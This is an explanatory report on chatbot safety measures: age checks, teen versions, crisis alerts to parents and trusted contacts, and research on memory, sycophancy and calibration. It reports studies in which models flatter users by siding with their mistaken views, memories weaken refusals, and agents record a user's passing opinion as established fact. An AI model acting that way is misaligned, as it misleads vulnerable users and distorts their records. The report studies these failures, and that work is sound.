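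An adult whose account Anthropic has disabled can go to Yoti, another outside age-checking company, and prove her age with a selfie, an ID or Yoti's own app. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Being mistaken for a minor affects her more than it would on ChatGPT, because she has no access until she verifies. Anthropic says it has the rule because chatbot conversations pose a greater risk to younger people. The rule protects the girl from bad advice on Claude, but it also gives her a reason to hide her age, and if she does, Claude would answer her as an adult.

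Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, used to let teenagers use the same kind of chat as adults. Fortune (2025) reported that the company decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025 and offer them other activities, such as making videos and stories with characters. A guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes the restriction as in force. The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). If open-ended chat itself harms teenagers, the kind of filters other companies rely on would not be enough.

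Character.AI at first tried to identify minors partly by which characters users chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes a fuller system that combines the company's own tools with outside ones.

Google and Meta let teenagers use their chatbots but restrict what the chatbots do. *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) explains that Google estimates age from signals such as what people search for and which kinds of video they watch on YouTube. If Google misjudges an adult's age, the adult can correct it with a selfie or an ID. The changes Brooks lists affect YouTube, Maps, advertising and the app store. For Gemini, Google describes extra filters for signed-in minors, meant to stop the chatbot from claiming to be a person,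 professing human emotions or playing a harmful character. Google's *An update on our mental health work* also mentions protections meant to keep Gemini from acting as a minor's companion.

Children under 13 can use Gemini only if a parent turns it on. Google advises those parents to teach their child that Gemini is not a friend and should not be used to discuss personal problems or secrets. That would rule out most personal advice, but only if the parent explains the rule and the child follows it.

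Meta applies its teen settings to people who give a teenager's birth date and to those it suspects of lying about being adults. By default, its assistant, Meta AI, should give answers suitable for ages 13 and over. Parents can choose a stricter setting that makes it decline more requests. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version, according to an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). The two executives also promised parents information about the topics their teenagers discuss with the assistant. OpenAI's controls do not offer this, a difference that could matter to a girl who wants to keep her antidepressants private.

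### Mistakes in a million accounts

Every age detector misses some minors and wrongly flags some adults as minors. The number of wrongly flagged adults depends heavily on how many adults use the service. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its detector catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are assumptions, since OpenAI has not published its own. The 10% is realistic for at least Character.AI, where SiliconANGLE put the share of under-18s at about that level.

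| | Minors | Adults | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen version | 90,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Adult version | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

A third of the people in the teen version are adults, even though the detector classifies 95% of adults correctly. If only 2% of accounts belonged to minors, the same detector would put 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults in the teen version, so nearly three quarters of the people there would be adults.

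OpenAI's default to the teen version in uncertain cases catches more minors but also misplaces more adults. Suppose again that 10% of users are minors, and that this more cautious rule raises the share of minors caught to 95% and the share of adults misplaced to 10%. The teen version then holds 95,000 minors and 90,000 adults. That is 5,000 more minors and 45,000 more adults than under the less cautious rule, or nine more misplaced adults for each additional minor caught.

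Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor gets the teen version, which lacks some content and features, until she shows her face or an ID. A minor whom it mistakes for an adult gets none of the teen protections. Mildly inconveniencing nine adults may be justified if it protects one child, but the burden on adults is greater if the teen version also withholds medical information they need, or if many of them object to the identity check.

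A mistake about age can also undo protections a family has already set up. When ChatGPT identifies a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's as 18 or older, parental controls and safety alerts end. OpenAI notifies both the teenager and the parent, and the parent can send a new invitation, but the alerts don't start again until the teenager accepts it.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced an alert that adults set up themselves. A user aged 18 or over (19 or over in South Korea) names one adult whom ChatGPT may notify in a crisis. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week for the alert to take effect. Either side can end the arrangement. The contact does not need a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*.

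After that, automated systems monitor the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern. The May announcement describes this concern as self-harm. OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, uses the narrower term suicide, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. Someone who self-harms without wanting to die might fit only the first description.

Before anyone at OpenAI reads a conversation the system has flagged, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify her contact. It also encourages her to reach out to that person herself and suggests ways to begin. According to the help page, if the user has not received this notice, the conversation does not go to the reviewers and OpenAI does not notify the contact. That assurance covers only this feature, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a separate process in which trained staff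 review accounts and conversations that automated systems have flagged for possible violence.

The early notice lets the user act before anyone else does. She may also react by closing the app or removing the contact, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if she removes the contact during the review.

A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. If the reviewers find a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. The message says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it doesn't include any details from the chat.

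The contact therefore has to start a difficult conversation without knowing what the user wrote. OpenAI links to expert guidance that advises contacts to ask directly about suicide, because research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. The company also warns that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. A contact who is asleep or travelling may see the message hours later.

The 45-year-old woman could, for example, name her sister. The feature responds to signs of suicide risk, not to bad advice, so it would do nothing about an ordinary mistake in her medication. It is also optional, so it misses people who never thought they would need it and those who have nobody to name.

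### Alerts to parents and emergency services

The 15-year-old is too young for Trusted Contact, but her parent can receive alerts, which OpenAI turns on by default when a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Automated systems flag signs of serious self-harm, and trained reviewers then check for acute distress. If they find it, OpenAI sends the parent a message by email, text or push notification with links to support. OpenAI also notifies the parent if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. It added alerts related to eating disorders with ChatGPT for Teens.

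Like the Trusted Contact message, the parental alert leaves out the conversation. Unlike the Trusted Contact procedure, OpenAI's description of the parental alert does not include a notice to the teenager before the review, so the girl may first hear of the review from her mother. She also did not choose the recipient freely, since teen accounts can link only to a parent or guardian.

OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be wrong, but its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) states that alerting a parent who can step in is better than staying silent. At the time, the company was also working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. For threats to other people, its policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk.

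Meta (2026) introduced a similar alert for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. An AI system flags chats that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, and staff review every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or a teenager seems at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in the year before the announcement. Meta does not report how many of those referrals involved someone in danger.

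Claude's crisis feature notifies only the user. When a separate detection system finds signs of distress, a banner offers a helpline and a tool for making a safety plan. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that the company does not send users' conversations to the helplines and that ignoring the banner does not affect their account. Because no relative is told, a girl who fears her mother's reaction has less reason to hide how she feels, but nobody checks on her if she dismisses the banner.

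### Why people review the alerts

Serious danger is rare among users, and this makes most automatic alarms false even when the detector is good. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is in serious danger, and that a detector catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. Among 1,000,000 users, 1,000 are in danger and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 people. The share of alarms that are correct is

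**900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%**

For each person in danger, about 11 others set off an alarm. If ChatGPT sent every alarm straight to a relative, nearly 10,000 families would receive a frightening message for no reason. Parents might also learn to ignore the messages, which would make the correct ones much less useful.

Human review removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses some real cases. In the table below, strict reviewers forward 95% of the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. Cautious reviewers, who alert the family when in doubt, as Meta does, forward 99% of the real cases but dismiss only 80% of the false alarms. All these rates are made up for illustration.

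| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | People in danger with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| Strict review | 855 | about 500 | 63% | 145 |
| Cautious review | 891 | about 2,000 | 31% | 109 |

Strict review cuts false alerts by 95% but also misses 45 people in danger whom the detector had flagged. In both kinds of review, strangers at the company read the private conversations of 10,890 people, most of whom were never in danger. Review makes a mistaken message to these users' families less likely, but it gives the users less privacy from the company. It also takes time, which may matter a great deal to somebody in immediate danger.

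The choice between strict and cautious review depends on how the benefit of a correct alert compares with the harm of a false one. If p is the chance that an alert is correct, B the benefit of a correct alert and C the harm of a false one, alerts do more good than harm on average when

**p × B > (1 − p) × C**

Without review, a correct alert would have to do at least 11 times as much good as a false one does harm for the alerts to do more good than harm overall. It may well do that if it saves a life and the false one causes an awkward phone call. Moving from strict to cautious review is harder to justify, because it adds 36 correct alerts and about 1,500 false ones. Each extra correct alert then has to outweigh roughly 42 false ones.

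Companies that prefer to alert when in doubt assume that B is much larger than C. For many families this is plausible. For the girl, a false alert could reveal to her mother that she has been talking about her distress, damage what trust is left between them, and teach her not to write about it again. If many teenagers react this way, the detector will also catch a smaller share of real cases. The companies' documents contain no data on how often this happens.

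The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic can show its banner without human review. The user can dismiss a false alarm with a click, so the company can tolerate many of them. It says it would rather offer support to people who do not need it than miss somebody who does.

Knowing the real rates would settle much of this. Torney and Radesky ask OpenAI to publish how often its systems fail to send a needed alert, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. Outside testers have tried to measure some of these failures by posing as users.

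### Safety summaries

Both alerts and safe replies depend on recognising danger. A message may look harmless on its own but not alongside the rest of the conversation. For example, the girl's question about lowering her dose means something different if she wrote last week, in another chat, that she saw no point in going on.

Some risk becomes apparent only over a long conversation, which makes it harder for a model to respond well. In tests Anthropic published in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of the longer conversations. The two sets of test cases differed in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole gap.

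OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's safety summaries, which are short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, such as suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT may then calm the situation, withhold details or point the user to help.

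The notes resemble persistent memory, but OpenAI keeps them separate from it, does not use them to personalise ordinary answers, and retains them only for a limited time. The company does not state how long, or whether users can read, correct or delete them. A user who has turned memory off might want to know whether ChatGPT still writes such notes about her.

OpenAI tested its updates on conversations built to resemble high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, that rate improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the rate for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

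OpenAI does not say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, and it gives no starting levels. If the model had given the safe response in 40% of the suicide and self-harm cases before the update, a relative gain of 50% would have brought it to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would have brought it to 90%. Anthropic reports the levels before and after. Its rate in long conversations rose from 56% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 86% with Opus 4.5, a gain of 30 percentage points, or 54% in relative terms.

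These tests used constructed cases, so even a large gain cannot show that fewer users came to harm. OpenAI also chose which response counted as safe. A model might pass such a test by refusing to discuss how to lower a dose, although refusing could also harm the girl.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by the company, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a small slip, or that five in six are perfect and one in six gets the lowest mark. The second pattern would be more worrying, because a note that wrongly describes the woman as suicidal could make ChatGPT withhold an ordinary answer from her, and she would not know why.

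OpenAI looked for side effects of this kind in everyday chats. It found that answer quality stayed about the same and that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for typical conversations but less informative about the small group of people with a mistaken summary, because their chats would barely affect an average over ordinary chats.

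## Tests of models with and without memory of the user

OpenAI's safety summaries carry only warning signs from one conversation to the next, while ordinary memory can carry anything a user has mentioned, including her illnesses, debts and opinions. Researchers have tested how such information changes a model's answers, mostly with memory they built themselves, because the memory features of commercial chatbots are hard to study from outside. They found that models may give a user advice that is unsafe for her when they have little information about her, but often agree with her too readily when they have more.

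### How persistent memory works

Persistent memory doesn't change the model itself, only the text it receives. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, a set of standard tests for memory, describe the usual process. A program extracts short statements from a past conversation, such as "user takes an antidepressant" or "user thinks she no longer needs it", and stores them outside the model. When the user asks something new, the program retrieves the statements that seem related and inserts them into the model's input:

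**input = standing instructions + notes about the user + new question**

To find the notes related to a question, a program typically turns the question and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. Many chatbots seem to skip this step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular assistants usually place a fixed set of notes in the system prompt at the start of each conversation. Its evidence is system prompts that people have extracted from the products. With this design, the model receives the note about the antidepressant even when the girl wants help with an essay.

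Some systems write a memory profile, a short text summary of the user, instead of a list of separate facts. Users rarely write either kind of memory. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in a US journalism review, describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking, and the entries covered people's goals, intentions and beliefs as well as facts about them.

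Stored beliefs are a particular problem because extraction can leave out the chatbot's corrections. For example, the girl might write that she no longer needs her tablets, and the chatbot might reply that she may feel well because she is taking them. If the program stores only what she wrote, a later conversation starts from her belief without the correction.

### When the model knows too little

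The reply about antidepressants was accurate but still put the girl at risk. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) call the quality it lacked "user welfare safety", meaning the safety of advice for a particular person who acts on it, given their circumstances. They tested for it by putting health and financial questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the leading models at the time.

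The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts and used AI models to turn requests for advice into general questions. They kept six questions on each of eight themes, such as managing debt and owning a home. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability and listed 14 facts about each. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as heavy debt, a chronic illness and no one to help.

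The three models received only the plain questions. OpenAI's o3 model then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a client whose profile it was given. Both scores had to reflect how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards.

For highly vulnerable clients, the average score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") once the judge had the profile, with all three models and on both health and financial questions. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score fell by about one point on health questions and barely changed on financial ones. For clients of low vulnerability, it stayed at about 5 or rose towards 6.

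The judge scored the same answers in both rounds, so the drop shows how much risk a test misses when the grader knows nothing about the user. Scores for low-vulnerability clients did not fall in the same way, which suggests that the profiles weren't just prompting the judge to look harder for problems. A more serious weakness is that nobody compared o3's scores with those of doctors or financial advisers. Kempermann and colleagues also warn that the exact numbers depend on the judge's instructions and the scale. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that generic scores understate the risk to vulnerable people than that the gap is exactly two points.

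People often mention something about themselves when they ask for advice, so in a second study the researchers added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts using two rankings. For each theme, 10 professionals ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them.

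With five facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without the profile. Whose ranking the researchers used made no significant difference, since the two rankings were similar and shared an average of 4.5 of the top five facts on health themes. The remaining gap therefore does not seem to come from users choosing the wrong facts to mention. Five facts may be too few, or the models may not make enough use of them, but the study does not show which.

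What people say they would disclose can also differ from what they type. Memory could supply some of the missing facts from earlier conversations, but Kempermann and colleagues did not test this.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies a similar method to real ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South. A judge scored each conversation with and without the health profile the user had built up over time. In one conversation from Nigeria, ChatGPT recommended only common, healthy foods, and the score dropped from 7 to 1 when the judge received the profile. Such advice could harm someone whose kidney disease rules out some of those foods. This conversation is one of four the paper presents as examples of steep drops, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

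The same paper finds that the profile mainly shows whether the advice poses any risk to the user, while the text alone usually shows how severe the harm would be. In the formula for expected harm, knowing the user would therefore help most in estimating the chance that the advice is wrong for her. A test without profiles can still identify advice that would cause severe harm if it were wrong, but it can't reliably identify which users it would be wrong for.

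*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates AI mental health support over time, also considers whether advice comes at the right moment. It treats long-term advice as premature for someone in immediate crisis, unless they ask for it. A model that remembers the girl's history perfectly could still suggest a sleep routine on a night when she needs somebody to stay with her.

### When the model agrees too much

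*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use information about a user to please her rather than advise her well. For about two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI. They sent an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then wrote ten requests for advice, based on Reddit posts about everyday conflicts over things like eating habits and travel. The Reddit community had judged every poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". Five models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. For comparison, the models also answered after long artificial conversations that contained nothing about the student.

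An AI judge, GPT-4o, counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that were sycophantic without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
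| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

An increase of 45 points would take Gemini from about three uncritical answers in ten to between seven and eight. The profiles probably didn't give the models good reasons to side with the students, because the researchers had written conflicts that any student might have asked about, and the profiles contained nothing about what had happened in them.

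Jain and colleagues suspect that the increase came from the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile in the prompt. The amount of information doesn't explain it, because the full conversations contained everything in the profiles and more, yet had a much smaller effect on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini. The artificial conversations also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, so a long input may be enough to make a model less critical. If the instruction is the main cause, a company could keep the profile and change the instruction, but the study did not test the two separately.

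The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample of answers. Random errors at that rate would make a real difference look smaller but would not create one. The judge could exaggerate the effect only if it systematically misread personalised answers, for example by missing criticism phrased in a friendly tone.

The sample is a larger limitation, because students asking about minor quarrels may not resemble a 45-year-old with debts or a 15-year-old on medication. Two weeks is also short compared with a year of use. The researchers had to build their own memory profiles because the companies do not offer their memory features through the interface researchers use. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that memory need not make a model more agreeable, but ChatGPT's own memory might affect the same model differently.

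In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference. When the model could guess a student's politics accurately, the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model can therefore reflect a user's views in how it explains a subject without openly agreeing with her, which would be harder for her to notice.

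### Notes that do not belong in the answer

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 notes about an invented user. In 200 cases, the notes came from a different part of the user's life and should not have affected the answer. Another 200 cases included a belief or trait of the user, but the question called for an objective answer. In the remaining 100, a good answer depended on using the notes. This last group matters because a model could pass the first two by ignoring its memory.

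The median model failed 53% of the cases with irrelevant notes and about 97% of those with a stored belief, but only 16.5% of those with useful notes. Notes about education had the worst effect on health questions, distorting 61% of the answers. When the researchers gave the models randomly chosen notes from other cases, irrelevant notes affected the answers 2 to 12 times less often. This suggests that irrelevant notes cause the most trouble when they seem related to the question.

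Models that used helpful notes well did not necessarily resist misleading ones:

| Model | Let irrelevant notes intrude | Deferred to a stored belief | Failed to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

These figures do not estimate how often memory spoils an answer in ordinary use. The researchers had a program search for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also gave each model three attempts at the cases with irrelevant notes or stored beliefs, and counted a case as failed if any of the three answers was bad. If p is the chance that a single answer fails, and the three attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

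**1 − (1 − p)³**

A failure rate of 53% would then mean that about 22% of single answers fail. Some cases are harder than others, so the true share is between 22% and 53%. For stored beliefs, the same calculation gives a range of about 69% to 97%, which is very high even for deliberately difficult cases.

An AI judge scored these answers too. Six people compared answers from eight of the models, and their ranking closely matched the judge's. This agreement is better evidence for the comparison between models than for any single percentage. The breakdown by subject is less certain because only 17 of the cases with a stored belief concerned health and only 4 concerned money.

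Harmless memories of a user can also weaken a model's refusals. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that models with truthful, everyday memories of a user answered more of the requests they should have refused, apparently because the memories made the requests look innocent. The increase ranged from 16% to 244%, relative to the same models without memory. It was smallest for a system that stored more abstract notes, and adding a check for this kind of misreading reduced the increase.

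### Why reports give both "2–4 times" and "25 times"

Companies that build their own assistants can buy memory as a separate product. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three such products, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, in *Recalling Too Well*. The researchers work at Writer, which sells AI to businesses.

They started from 598 questions about science, medicine and morality. For each one, an AI model played a user who held a mistaken view and discussed it with an assistant. Later, another model had to answer the question. It received either the whole earlier conversation or the notes that a memory product had made from it. The researchers took the questions that the model answered correctly with no context, and counted how often it switched to the user's mistaken answer. These are the results for the moral questions:

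| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The figure of 25 times comes from one result in this table, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The multiple is large mainly because the starting rate was low. Kimi K2.5's rate rose by more percentage points with Mem0, but only by a factor of about four. Across the table, memory multiplied the rate by 2 to 25.

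The figure of 2–4 times comes from an earlier workshop version of *Recalling Too Well* and applies only to science questions. In the later version, the increases on science and medicine are smaller. The largest is from 7.1% to 17.9%, or 2.5 times, and in one combination the rate fell slightly. Neither multiple describes the effect of memory in general. A question about whether the user treated a friend badly differs from a factual question and is closer to the personal advice that people seek from chatbots.

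Bensal and colleagues trace most of the problem to extraction, which turns what a user said into short statements and drops the context that corrected it. Zep disputes part of this in *Sycophancy is a design choice*. The company points out that the figure of 25 times is for a competitor, and that Mem0's instructions tell it to extract memories only from the user's messages. It also argues that the test was unfair because the prompt told models to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories". A model that follows such a prompt will repeat any mistakes in the memories.

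Zep has a commercial interest, but the researchers' data partly support its second point. When they replaced the notes with the raw conversation and kept the memory prompt, the rate of switches on moral questions fell from 31.2% to 21.4%. With a minimal prompt, the same change reduced it from 27.7% to 12.6%. The prompt therefore accounts for some of the effect. But even with the minimal prompt, the notes led to more than twice as many switches as the conversation they came from. Zep's product also did worse than the whole conversation with every model on the moral questions.

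Memory can correct a model as well as mislead it. When the invented user held the right view, stored notes moved GPT-5.2 from a wrong answer to the right one in 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of science questions, depending on the setup. The model seems to give weight to what the user believes, whether or not it is true. This helps well-informed users, but the people who most need advice often hold wrong beliefs.

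A user may also get no sign that a stored belief has influenced the answer. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) describes tests that gave AI systems financial questions along with a misleading note about the user's preferences. When the note was delivered as a memory system would deliver it, accuracy fell less than when the note was in the prompt, but the models hardly ever acknowledged that it conflicted with the evidence.

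### Agents that write their own notes

In the tests above, the researchers or a separate program supplied the notes. Some newer assistants, known as agents, carry out tasks on their own and decide what notes to write. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two such systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a questionable claim during a first chat. The researchers then deleted the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new chat, so the claim could carry over only through the agent's notes.

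One user, for example, insisted that throwing things away is never right and wanted a method for keeping everything. The agent saved the method as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asked for a guide to help a client clear a cluttered room, without mentioning the method. In the guide, the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

Answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Some runs without a saved claim still failed because an agent can side with a mistaken view without remembering it. Part of the difference could be because agents tend to save claims they already find persuasive. But within the same task, runs with a saved claim still failed 28.4 percentage points more often, so differences between the claims cannot explain most of the gap.

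Agents also changed the claims when recording them. In 38.8% of runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact about her. In 25%, they left out that the claim came from the user. If the girl says one evening that she is probably better off without the tablets, and the agent records "user does better without medication", that note could affect its advice for months.

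Newer models do much better at this. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol, so the high failure rates in tests of older models are a poor guide to current products. Saved notes still matter, though. Across the newest models from four companies, answers relied on the claim in 40.8% of runs with a saved note and 16.8% of runs without one.

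An AI judge also scored these answers on a five-point scale. On 50 tasks that people had scored too, its score was within one point of the human score for 88% of answers. Even a one-point difference could change whether an answer failed, though, because a 3 counted as a failure and a 2 did not.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to turn memory off. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that removing all memories greatly reduces sycophancy but also makes answers much less accurate. Other fixes are meant to keep the useful notes. The table shows their effects in tests by three of the research teams. "Leakage" means that irrelevant notes affect the answer.

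| Repair | Effect on the problem | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on only notes very similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage falls from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful notes rise from 20% to 97% |
| Have a second model choose the notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage falls from 50% to 31%; sycophancy hardly changes | Failures rise from 19% to 27% |
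| Group notes by area of life (Hannoon and colleagues) | Leakage falls by 8.8 points on average; sycophancy stays near 95% | Failures fall from 23.3% to 20.7% |
| Warn the model that notes may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues) | Switches to the user's mistaken moral view fall from 41.0% to 26.5% | Accuracy on a memory test falls from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's side of the conversation (Bensal and colleagues) | Switches fall from 41.0% to 20.3% | Accuracy rises to 75.2% |
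| Replace separate facts with a prose summary (Bensal and colleagues) | Switches fall from 41.0% to 12.8% | Accuracy rises to 75.7% |

Keeping only the notes that closely resemble the user's question is little better than switching memory off, because it discards relevant notes that use different words. For example, a question about sleeping badly may not resemble a note about an antidepressant, even though the drug could be the cause.

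Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed the grouping method in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. A model sorts the notes under headings such as health, finance and family, and adds new headings as needed. The model that answers still receives all the notes. The method reduced leakage in all seven models without making them worse at using helpful notes. It works best when a note clearly belongs to one area, but a note such as "cannot afford her prescription" could go under health or finance. The tests used at most 16 notes per user, while a person who has used a chatbot for years may have hundreds.

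Grouping notes under headings barely affected sycophancy. A plausible reason is that a heading doesn't show whether a note records a belief or a fact. A user's mistaken belief about her medication belongs under "health", which is where the model should look when she asks about her tablets.

The two most successful repairs by Bensal and colleagues preserve what the assistant said, but neither is ready for a real product. In the version that included the assistant's side, the notes often attributed the assistant's correction to the user, so she appeared to hold two contradictory views. The version that used summaries had no way to update them, and they would probably get worse as conversations accumulated. The researchers tried these repairs only on Mem0, the product with the most sycophantic results.

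Other proposals vary how much influence each note has. *MemAdapter* (2026) examines how a retrieved note would affect the answer under different circumstances, then limits the note's influence when the evidence for the current task conflicts with it. This made the use of memory more reliable overall on three sets of tests. The memory system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* separates the latest information on each topic from older notes, and labels what it retrieves as background so that the model does not treat it as a new message. Such a label could help with the out-of-date medication list that OpenAI warns about, if a later conversation reveals that the medications have changed.

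Users can correct some mistakes themselves, but in these tests corrections worked much less well once the system had saved the mistake. In Bensal and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 adopted the mistaken moral view in only 6.9% of cases when the user admitted the mistake in the original conversation, before Mem0 had made its notes, compared with 42.1% when the user did not admit it. Mao and colleagues tested agents running MiniMax-M3 by having users take back a claim after the agent had saved it. With Hermes-Agent, this reduced failures on related questions only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified reduced them to 27.8%. Even after two requests to correct or delete the note, about three quarters of the saved claims remained.

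## Tests of whether a model's wording matches its accuracy

A model can word a guess as firmly as a well-supported fact. If the girl reads "you can stop after two weeks", she cannot tell from the sentence whether it is a guess. Researchers have tested how well wording matches accuracy, mostly with factual questions, because they can mark those answers right or wrong.

### Three kinds of confidence

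*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) separates three easily confused kinds of confidence. Internal confidence is the probability the model gives to an answer. A language model generates text in small pieces and computes a probability for every possible next piece, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability it gives to A, B, C and D. For an open question, they can ask it many times and count how often the answers agree.

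Worded confidence is the confidence a reply expresses, either through hedges such as "probably" or as a number such as "80% sure". Perceived confidence is how sure the reader thinks the model is. These can differ widely from each other and from how consistently the model gives the same answer. For example, a model might give the same answer about antidepressants in six attempts out of ten, write that a girl can "very likely" stop taking them, and leave her thinking that this is almost certain.

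A model can have high internal confidence in a false answer. For example, it might repeat a common myth in ten out of ten attempts.

### How to measure calibration

Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure the error, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

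**calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − confidence|**

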